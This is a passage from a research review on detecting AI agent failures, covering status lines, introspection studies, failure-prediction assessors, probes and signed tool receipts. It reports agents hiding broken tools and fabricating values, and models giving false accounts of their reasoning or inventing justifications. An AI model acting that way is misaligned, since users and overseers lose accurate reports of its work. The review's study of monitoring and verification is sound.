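The 0.0% result also differs greatly from what Guo and colleagues found. Many of their broken tools returned error messages, and the agents still hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs. Different models may explain some of the gap. The framework's standing instructions probably don't, because Sethi and colleagues also tested the Smolagents prompt and again found no dishonest responses to explicit errors. The tasks seem a more likely explanation. An agent that can't open a report on drug doses can still search the web, guess from general knowledge or choose one of the options in the question, whereas an agent that can't retrieve a fictional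 account balance has no other way to find it. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat an error on one step as a minor glitch to work around, which fits this explanation. So the 0.0% result applies to a single lookup with no alternative route, and doesn't show that agents report every failure that produces an error message.

Instructions to rely on the tool account for only part of the problem, since the dishonest rate was still 10.17% without them. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts that ship with nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a tool failure in any of them. The dishonest rate was highest, at 24.67%, with CrewAI's prompt, which has the strongest demand for a final answer. That test used a different procedure, so its result isn't directly comparable.

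### A required line about the result

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the deployment prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and it had to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. The instruction listed the kinds of output that counted as failures, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 97 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). Item by item, 92 responses improved and one got worse.

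Other wordings helped less. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output brought the rate to 4.51%, and adding a verification instruction without naming a failure state brought it to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an approved alternative to answering. This matches the earlier benchmark, where agents hid fewer failures once the answer format no longer required a definite choice. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate that explanation, because the most effective instruction also listed bad responses and required the model to give a verdict before writing anything else.

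The researchers chose the instruction fairly carefully, trying five candidates on half of the 16 domains and then testing the chosen one on the other half. It also worked when they added it to the frameworks' own prompts, but less well. Rates fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with Smolagents. The Smolagents rate only halved, compared with a sixteenfold reduction in the main experiment.

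Other software can also check the line and raise an alert when it reads FAILED or is missing. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while between 45.8% and 49.1% of responses without the line contained a fabrication. This check would still miss an invented value under a line that reads OK. Sethi and colleagues also saw a few responses in which a correct FAILED was followed by a false explanation, so the line is more trustworthy than the explanation beneath it.

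However, every tool response in the benchmark was unusable, so FAILED was always the right verdict. A model that wrote FAILED every time, whatever the tool returned, would have looked perfect. To know how much a FAILED line should change anyone's mind, one needs the ratio

P(FAILED | unusable response) / P(FAILED | usable response),

and the experiment gives no estimate of the denominator. The wording gives some reason to worry about it. Because an empty result counts as a failure, a search that correctly finds no vice presidents at a company would also produce FAILED. That may be a reasonable precaution, given what Li and colleagues found, but it would interrupt sound work whenever the true answer is "none".

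The evidence that the status line works also comes from only one model, which is no longer recent. Three further models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) showed the same general pattern of fabrication, but the researchers didn't test the status line on them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the model it judged. One person checked its labels on 30 responses and agreed with it on 94.4% of the items within the tools' scope.

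### What a model can say about its method

The status line concerns something the model can read in its context, but questions about method are harder. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one making a rough estimate of the total and the other working out the last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

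Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but learned to do sums by whatever internal strategy produced the right next word. Nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method. This is a more general problem than Heller's "borrowed voice", in which the report takes its vocabulary from the request. The model gave the textbook description of carrying even though the question about 36 + 59 didn't mention it, so removing suggestive words from a request wouldn't necessarily make the account of the method accurate.

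This was a false explanation rather than a substitution, because nobody had asked for a particular way of adding. A second example from Anthropic is closer to a substitution. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. This replaced the requested calculation with a justification written to look like one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the model could have done a calculation that the researchers couldn't see.

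Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews experiments in which the correct option in every worked example came first. The models learned to favour the first option, but when asked to explain their choices, they generally gave reasons unrelated to position. In other experiments, researchers planted hints in the prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. These hints don't fit neatly into a division between events and procedures, because the model could read the hint in its context but needed knowledge of its procedure to report that the hint had influenced its answer.

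### When someone else changes the output

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested self-monitoring by replacing each "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the model wrote it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 openly available models. Models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, but stated that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall. More often they invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

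Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln *p* for a token to which the model had assigned probability *p*. Average surprisal rose after the swaps in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At the top of that range, the typical probability of the tokens after the swap was about 42% lower than in an undisturbed answer. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registers the change internally, even though almost none can report what happened.

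The higher surprisal may not mean that the models recognised a disturbance to their own output, since a stray "scarf" makes the next few words harder to predict even for a model reading someone else's text. The result for explicit awareness may underestimate the models, because nobody told them that tampering was possible, and the software went on replacing "the" while they tried to comment on it. One model wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern" because it couldn't write the missing word. Cetoli also tested only fairly small models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and no frontier systems.

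A related experiment on stronger models had a more encouraging result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into Claude's response and then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey added a representation of bread to the model's activations (the numerical states inside it) at a point before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. A model would need this sort of access to detect its own substitutions.

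But the mechanism Lindsey demonstrated compares an output with what the model was already disposed to produce, not with the user's request. If a model took "group by meaning" to call for a keyword sort from the start, its output would match its earlier state, and the mechanism would give no warning. This is an inference from the experiment, which Lindsey didn't design to study substituted tasks.

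### Evidence for real self-knowledge

Lindsey's main experiment supports a stronger claim than the bread example. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and injected that pattern into the model while asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought. When the injection had the right strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected their visible text, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words.

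Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through a route inside the model and not through its earlier output. The causal requirement rules out any report, even a true one, that would have read the same after a different operation. He also looks for some internal recognition of the state before the model puts it into words, though he has only indirect evidence for that. Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm" and that the set-up is unnatural. The most capable models he tested performed best, so newer ones may do better.

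Other studies compare what a model knows about itself with what an outsider could work out. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from examples of that behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which suggests it had information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The review calls the overall evidence mixed.

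*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the study closest to the question of method, describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices about things like flats and refrigerators, using random weights for five attributes. In a separate conversation, the models stated how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their statements correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while untrained versions did no better than chance. So a model can give a partly correct account of how it decides, even when common sense offers no clue. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The models may also have been recalling weights that training had stored as facts, rather than observing their decisions.

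*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more confident conclusion. It introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from outside inference and reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. The ability arose without specific training, but it didn't carry over easily from one task or model to another. This seriously limits the use of self-reports as a general alarm, because a developer would have to test them for each model and each kind of task.

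Models are also good at predicting whether they will refuse a request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, along with paraphrases, and then made the same requests in fresh conversations. The predictions were right 80.0% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B, 88.9% for GPT-5.2, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

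Part of that success probably comes from reading the request, which an outsider could do equally well. The test set had five levels of harmfulness, and Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level and 57% at the next one up. If they answered everything milder than these two levels and refused everything worse, someone who knew only the level could predict the outcome about 93% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 does slightly better than this rough baseline, Sonnet 4 about equals it, and the other two models do worse. Gondil compares the models' predictions with their behaviour but not with an outsider's predictions, so the study can't show how much of their accuracy comes from self-knowledge.

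Gondil separates a model's ability to distinguish the two outcomes from its bias towards predicting one of them. The measure of that ability is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, a hit is a correctly predicted refusal, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. Llama scored 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5 at 3.25, but it predicted refusal far too readily and was right about only 68.7% of the requests it consistently answered. A self-report can therefore carry useful information and still make a poor alarm until someone adjusts its threshold. The models' confidence ratings helped with Sonnet 4.5, which was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the top rating. They didn't help with GPT-5.2, which gave the top rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

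### How much of Heller's premise survives

AI systems can sometimes notice and report their own substitutions. Agents often have the evidence of a failure in their context, and at least one model can be made to report it nearly every time with a plain instruction. Models can also predict most of their own refusals, and some have limited access to their internal states. Lack of self-knowledge is therefore a poor explanation when an agent doesn't mention that a tool returned an error. The request, the prompt or the model's training gave it too little reason to mention the problem.

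The status line nevertheless supports the practical half of Heller's proposal, governance without self-knowledge. An instruction to classify what the tool had returned was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any insight into its tendency to repeat redacted values. The rule also covered a broad class of events, so nobody had to identify each kind of request that caused trouble, as governed markers would require. But the model still has to apply the rule, and the weaker results with other frameworks' prompts show that it may not. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting disguised failures into explicit errors before they reach the model, so that ordinary software would do part of the job.

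Instructions can't enable a model to detect some events. An agent that receives zero results for "vice_president" can't tell whether the data service failed to interpret the query or has no matching records unless it makes another query or sees a list of accepted terms. Better introspection wouldn't help because the missing information is in the data service.

The premise holds up much better for methods. The positive findings concern injected concepts, trained preferences and short predictions, often with success rates far too low for an alarm, and none of these studies asked a model whether it had carried out the analysis a user requested. In the transcript case, an agent instructed to state how many of the 40 files it had opened might well answer "12" honestly, since the calls are in its context, and software could count them anyway. Its report of whether it grouped the answers by meaning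 or by keyword would be much less reliable if the sorting took place inside the model. It could follow the instruction to report its method and still incorrectly write "by meaning".

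## Can a request be flagged before the work begins?

A developer can flag a request before the work starts without a report from the system. The simplest way is to compare the request with a list of requests that have gone wrong before. A separate model trained on the system's past results can also evaluate requests that nobody has seen before. With some systems, a developer can read the model's internal state just before or just after it begins to answer.

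### Lists of known patterns

Heller's governed markers are one pattern list, but anyone who logs the substitutions they catch could build a similar list for any system. Such a list takes little work to build and is easy to read, and each entry comes from a real case.

Like Heller's markers, any list that matches wording will miss reworded requests. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *AgentDecept*, compiled phrases from the written reasoning of each of four models that indicated confidence or doubt, such as "no mistake" or "I'm stuck". They used these phrases to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. The full lists sorted right answers from wrong ones with 85.1% accuracy on average. When a random half of the phrases was removed, average accuracy fell to 67.2%, and for one model it fell from 82.3% to 51.1%, close to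 chance. The result is only suggestive for users' requests, because the phrases came from the models' reasoning. But requests from many different people probably vary more in wording than the reasoning of a single model, which tends to repeat stock phrases.

Small changes to a prompt can also produce very different results, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*. An entry based on one wording may therefore be wrong about another, even if the software correctly recognises that the two mean the same thing.

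Lists also flag too much, because each entry covers a whole type of request and the system may handle most of those requests properly. If a system replaces the operation in three of every ten requests to group text by meaning, an entry for all such requests interrupts seven jobs the system would have done properly for every three it would not. A narrower entry, such as "group more than 30 long transcripts by meaning", might interrupt fewer jobs unnecessarily, but it would miss a replacement in a job with 25 transcripts.

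When a new model replaces the old one, the list can flag work the new model does well or miss work it does badly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared 15 language models on tasks that require picking out relevant information. Models that reason at length before answering kept some success at difficulty levels beyond the point where the others levelled off, so a list made with one of the weaker models would flag some work that a reasoning model does well. Zhou and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can leave the small model worse at spatial reasoning. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore see failures that are not on its list.

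### Estimating what the list lacks

Suppose people have detected 60 substitutions and sorted them into types, and 15 of those types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet on the list:

P(new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N* = 15 / 60 = 25%.

Here *N* is the number of cases and *N*₁ is the number of types seen only once. We can see why this works by treating each of the 60 cases in turn as the latest to arrive. A list built from the other 59 would lack that case's type only if none of them shared it, which is true for 15 of the 60.

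The rule assumes that cases arrive independently and that the mix of types stays the same, so the count has to restart with each new model. Fifteen is also a small number, so the true chance could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

The estimate also depends on how finely the person keeping the list divides the types. If they merge single cases into broader types until only six singles remain, the estimate falls to 10%. The broader entries would catch more future cases but also flag more sound work, so a low estimate doesn't by itself show that the list is good.

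If a list entry stops every request of its type after the first detection, no type can produce a second case, and the estimate stays at 100% however complete the list becomes. One solution is a trial period in which the software logs each match but lets the work continue, so people can keep counting substitutions of known types.

A more serious problem is that the count includes only detected cases, so the 25% applies only to the next substitution that someone notices. Suppose the 60 detected cases came from 200 actual substitutions, and the other 140 were all of types that nobody ever notices. The list would then cover about three quarters of the noticeable 30% and none of the rest, which is less than a quarter of all substitutions. The real coverage would probably be better than that, since people also overlook cases of types they know, but nobody can tell from the 60 cases how much better.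 Finding out would require thoroughly checking a random sample of finished tasks, including tasks that nobody suspected.

### Learning from past results

An assessor can make a prediction about a request that resembles nothing on a list. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, describe it as an external system that predicts how well another system will do on a particular task, without running that system or seeing its output. To build one, a developer gives the system many tasks with known answers, records which ones it gets right, and trains a classifier on the results. For a system *s* and a new task *i*, the classifier then estimates

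P(*v* = 1 | *s*, *i*),

where *v* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An outside auditor can build an assessor, so the people who made the system don't have to mark their own work.

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for language models paired with assessors, which predict how likely the model is to succeed at each task. Assessors can't use the model's output, partly so that the model can't manipulate the verdict. The central measure is the accuracy-rejection curve. The assessor rejects the tasks where it rates success least likely, and the curve shows the model's accuracy on the remaining tasks as the share rejected grows.

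A small invented example shows how this works. An assessor rates ten tasks, and the system then attempts them all.

| Predicted chance of success | Actual result |
|---|---|
| 95% | Right |
| 90% | Right |
| 85% | Right |
| 80% | Right |
| 70% | Wrong |
| 60% | Right |
| 50% | Wrong |
| 40% | Right |
| 30% | Wrong |
| 20% | Wrong |

If the assessor rejects nothing, the system gets six of the ten tasks right (60%). Rejecting the bottom two leaves six right out of eight (75%), rejecting the bottom four leaves five out of six (83%), and rejecting the bottom six leaves four out of four (100%). A user who tolerates errors on 20% of accepted tasks could therefore accept six of the ten, and one who tolerates only 10% could accept four. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this accepted share the predictably valid region. At the 10% limit, the assessor rejects two tasks that the system would have got right.

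Another common measure is the AUROC, the probability that an assessor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, 21 of the 24 success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875.

Real assessors did much worse than this in PredictaBoard. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 assessor-model pairs, covering 41 language models, on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The assessors worked from numerical summaries of each question's text. Most were about as good as guessing, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The best language model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so it wasn't difficult to accept a fairly large set of questions with 80% accuracy. The accepted share shrank drastically when the required accuracy rose to 90%, and above 95% it fell almost to zero for every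 assessor. The same assessors accepted even smaller shares on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of difficult tasks.

These are basic assessors and older language models, so there is room for improvement. Human judgment doesn't seem to be an easy substitute, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

### Grading what a task demands

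The weak results may have come partly from the information these assessors used. Text summaries capture what a question is about, which may have little to do with what makes it hard. Zhou and colleagues instead grade each task on 18 scales of difficulty. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and complications such as how many small problems the task combines. A language model uses written rubrics to assign each level, from 0 to "5 or above". A nineteenth number measures how hard it would be to guess the answer.

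The same scales measure a system's ability, which is the level on each scale at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales faces a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). It will probably fail because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. An alert based on these grades can therefore include the reason for the expected failure, which would help a person decide whether to simplify the request, use another system or do the work themselves.

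Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on these 19 numbers, using the results of 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from tasks in its training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. An assessor that used text summaries fell from about 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on new ones, and a language model trained to predict success from the question itself fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Both of these alternatives dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Microsoft, which helped carry out the work, says in its summary *ADeLe* that *Nature* has since published it.

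Better grading isn't the only reason for the gap between these figures and PredictaBoard's, since even text summaries reached about 0.80 here. Zhou and colleagues combined benchmarks of very different difficulty, so an assessor could do well just by recognising the kind of task. Most of PredictaBoard's comparisons stayed within one benchmark, where recognising the kind of task probably helps less.

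How well predictions hold on unfamiliar tasks depends on how unfamiliar the tasks are. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses models' abilities on one mathematics benchmark to predict their answers on another, with average scores between 0.77 and 0.86 on the same measure. A request to group interviews by meaning is much further from most training data than one mathematics test is from another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has few tasks resembling an agent's work. On new benchmarks, their assessor lost the most accuracy with models that reason at length, as most frontier systems now do. They attribute this to gaps in the training data and a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models, and expect a wider range of questions to help.

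### Signals inside the model

Zhang, Fu and colleagues looked for signs of failure in four openly available reasoning models: GPT-oss-20B, QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of their tests used mathematics questions. One of their monitors divided the model's written reasoning into stages and used the phrase lists described earlier to compare how often confident and doubtful phrases appeared in each. If doubtful phrases were more common in too large a share of the stages so far, the monitor predicted failure. With GPT-oss-20B, only 2% of the reasoning was enough for this to work well.

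The other monitor worked before the model had written anything. It was a linear classifier that used the model's internal (hidden) state at the last token of the input to predict whether the answer would be right or wrong. On new questions from a mixture of benchmarks, it was correct 96.7% to 98.9% of the time. Predictions based only on the question's source were correct 63% to 67% of the time, and those based on features such as length and notation were correct 56% to 72% of the time. The monitor's accuracy was lower within a single benchmark of school-level word problems (70% to 89%) and on programming questions (77% to 94%).

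When a monitor predicted failure, software steered the model towards a short outline of a possible approach instead of a full attempt. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the better monitor for each model, this cut token use by 62.7% to 93.6% on questions the model had originally got wrong, and by 16% to 42% over all questions. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the monitors cut short attempts at no more than 4% of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

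The evidence that the hidden-state signal works on new material is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, then applied it to school word problems and a mathematics competition. It flagged between 90.5% and 100% of the questions the models got wrong. But a classifier that flagged every question would score 100%, and they don't report how many correctly answered questions theirs flagged in this test.

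Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker signal in one of the same models, GPT-oss-20B. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, they trained linear probes to predict whether the model would solve mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.78 at low reasoning effort and 0.64 at high effort, even though the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The AUROC may have fallen because more of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet when the model is set to high effort. A more complex probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was there in a form that was harder to read.

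The subject also affects how well a probe transfers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the average internal state before correct answers to trivia questions and subtracted the average before incorrect ones:

*w* = μ_correct − μ_incorrect.

They then scored new questions by how far the model's state lay along *w*. Across six open models, an external assessor did slightly better than this probe on trivia. On new factual topics, such as cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the probe beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. On mathematical word problems, neither the probe nor the assessor predicted success well.

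Signals from partway through a task may be less useful for long agent runs than for a single mathematics problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty and found them of limited use for predicting failure before the end of a run. An agent often abandons one line of search and starts another, so low confidence midway doesn't mean it will fail.

Customers of a closed system usually can't run probes. They may not be able to use a phrase monitor either, because it requires the model's full written reasoning.

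### Does an unspoken signal count as self-knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues also told the models to admit when a problem was beyond them. None of the four did so on any of the questions they had got wrong, yet the classifier could identify nearly all of those questions from the hidden states. The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested had worked much better, but it concerned a tool response in the model's context, whereas this instruction concerned the model's own ability.

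The alerts didn't require self-knowledge, and these models showed none, if self-knowledge includes being able to say correctly what one can do. A classifier read the hidden state, and the software then supplied an opening line saying the question was beyond the model's capability boundary. The problem of borrowed voice doesn't arise because the alert doesn't depend on how the model describes itself.

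The alert still depends on information inside the model, because the classifier can work only if the hidden state contains something related to the model's chance of success. So this method doesn't need a self-report, but unlike an external assessor, it isn't fully independent of the system.

It is less clear whether the signal is specific to the model. The hidden state might only reflect that a question is hard, which a good outside reader could also judge. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their result. Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some evidence that the signal also reflects the model's own ability. In their study, hidden states contained separate information about how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it, and the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. The trivia probe's advantage over external assessors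 on new factual topics suggests the same. Neither result shows that the model uses this information to determine what it reports.

An external assessor becomes unreliable when the system has few past results on similar tasks. A probe becomes unreliable when the model's state contains no sign of trouble, or contains one the probe wasn't trained to detect. Combining the two methods could improve an alarm if they miss different cases.

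The alert should also reach the person directly, because the model can contradict a warning that appears only in its answer. GPT-oss-20B sometimes began with the admission the software had supplied, then contradicted it and went back to attempting the question.

### Substitutions on tasks the system could have done

Lists can record substitutions directly, but the assessors and internal monitors described here predict failure. A system can fail without substituting another operation, and it can replace an operation it was able to perform. Smyth and colleagues' agents, for example, could have read the files they left unopened, so an accurate prediction of their ability would not have flagged the problem.

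Even a perfect predictor of inability would miss substitutions on tasks the system could have done. If 30 of 50 substitutions are of this kind, the predictor can catch at most the other 20, a hit rate of 40%. It would also flag tasks on which the system would have failed and reported the failure. And an assessor that reads only the request can't predict that a tool will break or that a data service will fail to apply a filter.

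An agent can also handle the same request differently each time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates the difficulty of a task from what goes wrong in a particular run. It cites a predictor for software repairs that reaches an AUROC of 0.841 using only facts available before the agent starts, which is about as good as some systems that monitor the agent as it works. Such predictions are useful for deciding which model to use or whether to attempt a task. But if an agent runs the same request ten times and takes a shortcut in three, a method based only on the request will give all ten runs the same score.

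A developer could train an assessor to predict substitution, since Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that assessors can learn to predict almost any measure of performance. But someone would first have to find the substitutions in a large number of past runs, and the assessor would tend to miss the kinds that their method missed. The assessor might also need different inputs, because opening only 12 of 40 transcripts may reflect what a system tends to do more than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares assessors that use only a task's demands with assessors that also use a model's propensities.

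Software can sometimes enforce part of the method without predicting anything. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a model chooses one of four ways of planning a task, and ordinary software then passes the task to a program built to carry out that kind of plan. Compared with an agent that wrote a plan and then acted step by step, this raised the success rate from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 36% to 44% on a set of software repairs. For the interviews, a program could pass all 40 transcripts to the model one at a time so the model couldn't leave any unopened, but it could still group the answers by their wording.

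## Can the record of what the system did be checked against its report?

Once the agent has finished, software can compare the trace, which records what the agent did, with the report before anyone relies on the result. This can show whether the agent read the material in full or took a shortcut, which can't be predicted from the request alone. The comparison only works if the agent couldn't have written or altered the trace. The software also has to find the statements in the report that the trace should support, which is the harder part.

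### How a signed receipt works

A receipt is a record of one tool call that the surrounding software writes and signs, so the model can't fake it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that uses these receipts, and gives the example of a request for emails from Alice.

The model asks for a mailbox search. The runtime (the program that executes the model's calls) performs the search and gets three emails back. It then records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts such as the senders' names, and a hash of both the input and the output. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different string. Finally, the runtime adds a signature:

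signature = HMAC(secret key; receipt ID, tool name, input hash, output hash, time).

HMAC is a standard function that computes a signature from a message and a key. Only someone who has the key can compute the right signature, and the runtime never gives the key to the model.

The model receives the search results and the receipt's ID, then writes its answer and labels each factual claim as coming directly from a tool's output, from an inference or comparison, from an outside source, from an empty result, or from nothing the agent retrieved. Basu takes these labels from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. A checking program then looks up the receipt for each claim, verifies the signature and compares the contents. If the model mentions five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. If the model writes that Alice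 seems worried, the program checks only that emails from Alice exist, and the user sees the claim marked as an inference. The whole process adds less than 15 milliseconds to a response.

The model has to label its own claims. Claude supplied the labels about 92% of the time and open models about 85%, and the program treats an unlabelled response as having no support. But it can detect a reference to a nonexistent call, a wrong count or a false "nothing found" even when the labels are missing or wrong.

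Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts. Anyone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count of three to five, and the signature would still be valid. The program could still recount the results from the saved output, because the signature covers the output's hash, but it would be simpler to sign every field.

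*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) points out that if the signing key sits in the same process as the agent, compromised code or plugins could use it to forge receipts. Maxwell's software therefore signs receipts in a separate process between the agent and its tools, and links them in a log so that nobody can reorder them unnoticed. When Maxwell altered 200 signed receipts, the software rejected them all. However, the signing process only records calls that pass through it, so an agent that also has direct access to a command line could open or change files without leaving a receipt.

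### Planted errors and real ones

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. The agent's response was sound in 600 of them. Basu inserted one of six kinds of error into each of the other 1,200, using each kind 200 times.

| Kind of error | How Basu inserted it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | Cited the ID of a call that did not exist | 94.2% |
| False absence | Replaced the answer with "no results found" | 91.3% |
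| Wrong fact | Changed a name, price or similar detail | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Changed the number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | Worded an inference as if the tool had returned it | 82.3% |
| Fabricated source | Added a web address the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The 94.2% in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Basu created these errors by citing IDs that weren't in the log, and the program detects them by looking up IDs in the log, so detection was almost guaranteed and it's unclear why the program missed any. A real agent that invents a result might cite a genuine receipt from another call, or cite nothing. The 87.6% for wrong counts is more informative, because the program had to find the number in a sentence and match it to the right receipt. Basu attributes some of the errors in Chinese to the program misreading numbers grouped by ten thousands.

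Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but this doesn't match the table. With equal numbers of each kind of error, the overall rate should be the average of the six rows, which is about 87%. The false-alarm rate was 4%, or about 24 of the 600 sound responses. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones and occur in different proportions.

Maxwell's test is much smaller but uses replies written by models. Two open models used tools through the signing process in 60 runs, and in many of these the software made a call fail, rejected its parameters or crashed the tool partway through. In 26 of the replies, the receipts didn't support the claims. Maxwell's program caught 25 of these, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies, a false-alarm rate of 38%.

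Six of those false alarms occurred because the program didn't recognise the names of the tools. In the other seven, the agent had honestly reported a failure, writing something like "I tried to save the file, but it failed", and the program split the sentence at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success. Receipts still helped, since the same program flagged 24 of the 34 sound replies when it ran without them.

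With only 34 sound replies, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 55%, but even 24% is six times Basu's figure. Both problems look fixable, but Maxwell, who founded the company that publishes the software, hasn't yet tested fixes for either. Together, the two studies suggest that the cryptography is easier than working out what an agent claims to have done, because a signature is either valid or invalid, while a program has to interpret ordinary prose to identify the agent's claims.

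### Genuine receipts, unsupported claims

An agent can attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. For example, it might open transcript 7 and then cite that call as evidence for a statement about transcript 31. The receipt is valid and the citation points to a real call, but that call doesn't support the statement.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute one hash over everything that has to match: the exact words of the claim and their position in the answer, the passage that supports them, the version of the source, and the sequence of events that led to the answer. They swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and their program detected 1,275 of the swaps. When a claim was moved from one answer to another, the combined hash caught 99% of cases, while a system that stored the citation and the trace separately caught 18%.

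Whether a passage supports a claim is a separate matter. One of the rules that Hu and colleagues tested accepts a claim when at least half of its distinct words appear in the cited passage:

|words in claim ∩ words in passage| / |words in claim| ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the claim is "no interviewee mentioned cost" and the passage is "one interviewee mentioned cost". Three of the claim's four words appear in the passage, so the score is 0.75 and the rule accepts a claim that the passage contradicts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the program rejected all 144 records that they had tampered with, but accepted all 16 unsupported claims that shared words with the source. They expected this and included those 16 claims to show the limits of the protection. A stricter rule, which checks for conflicts between claim and passage, still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a set that other people had judged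 independently.

A report on the interviews could therefore cite a real passage from a transcript the agent opened, with every signature valid, and still misrepresent the interviewee.

### Proofs that a model ran

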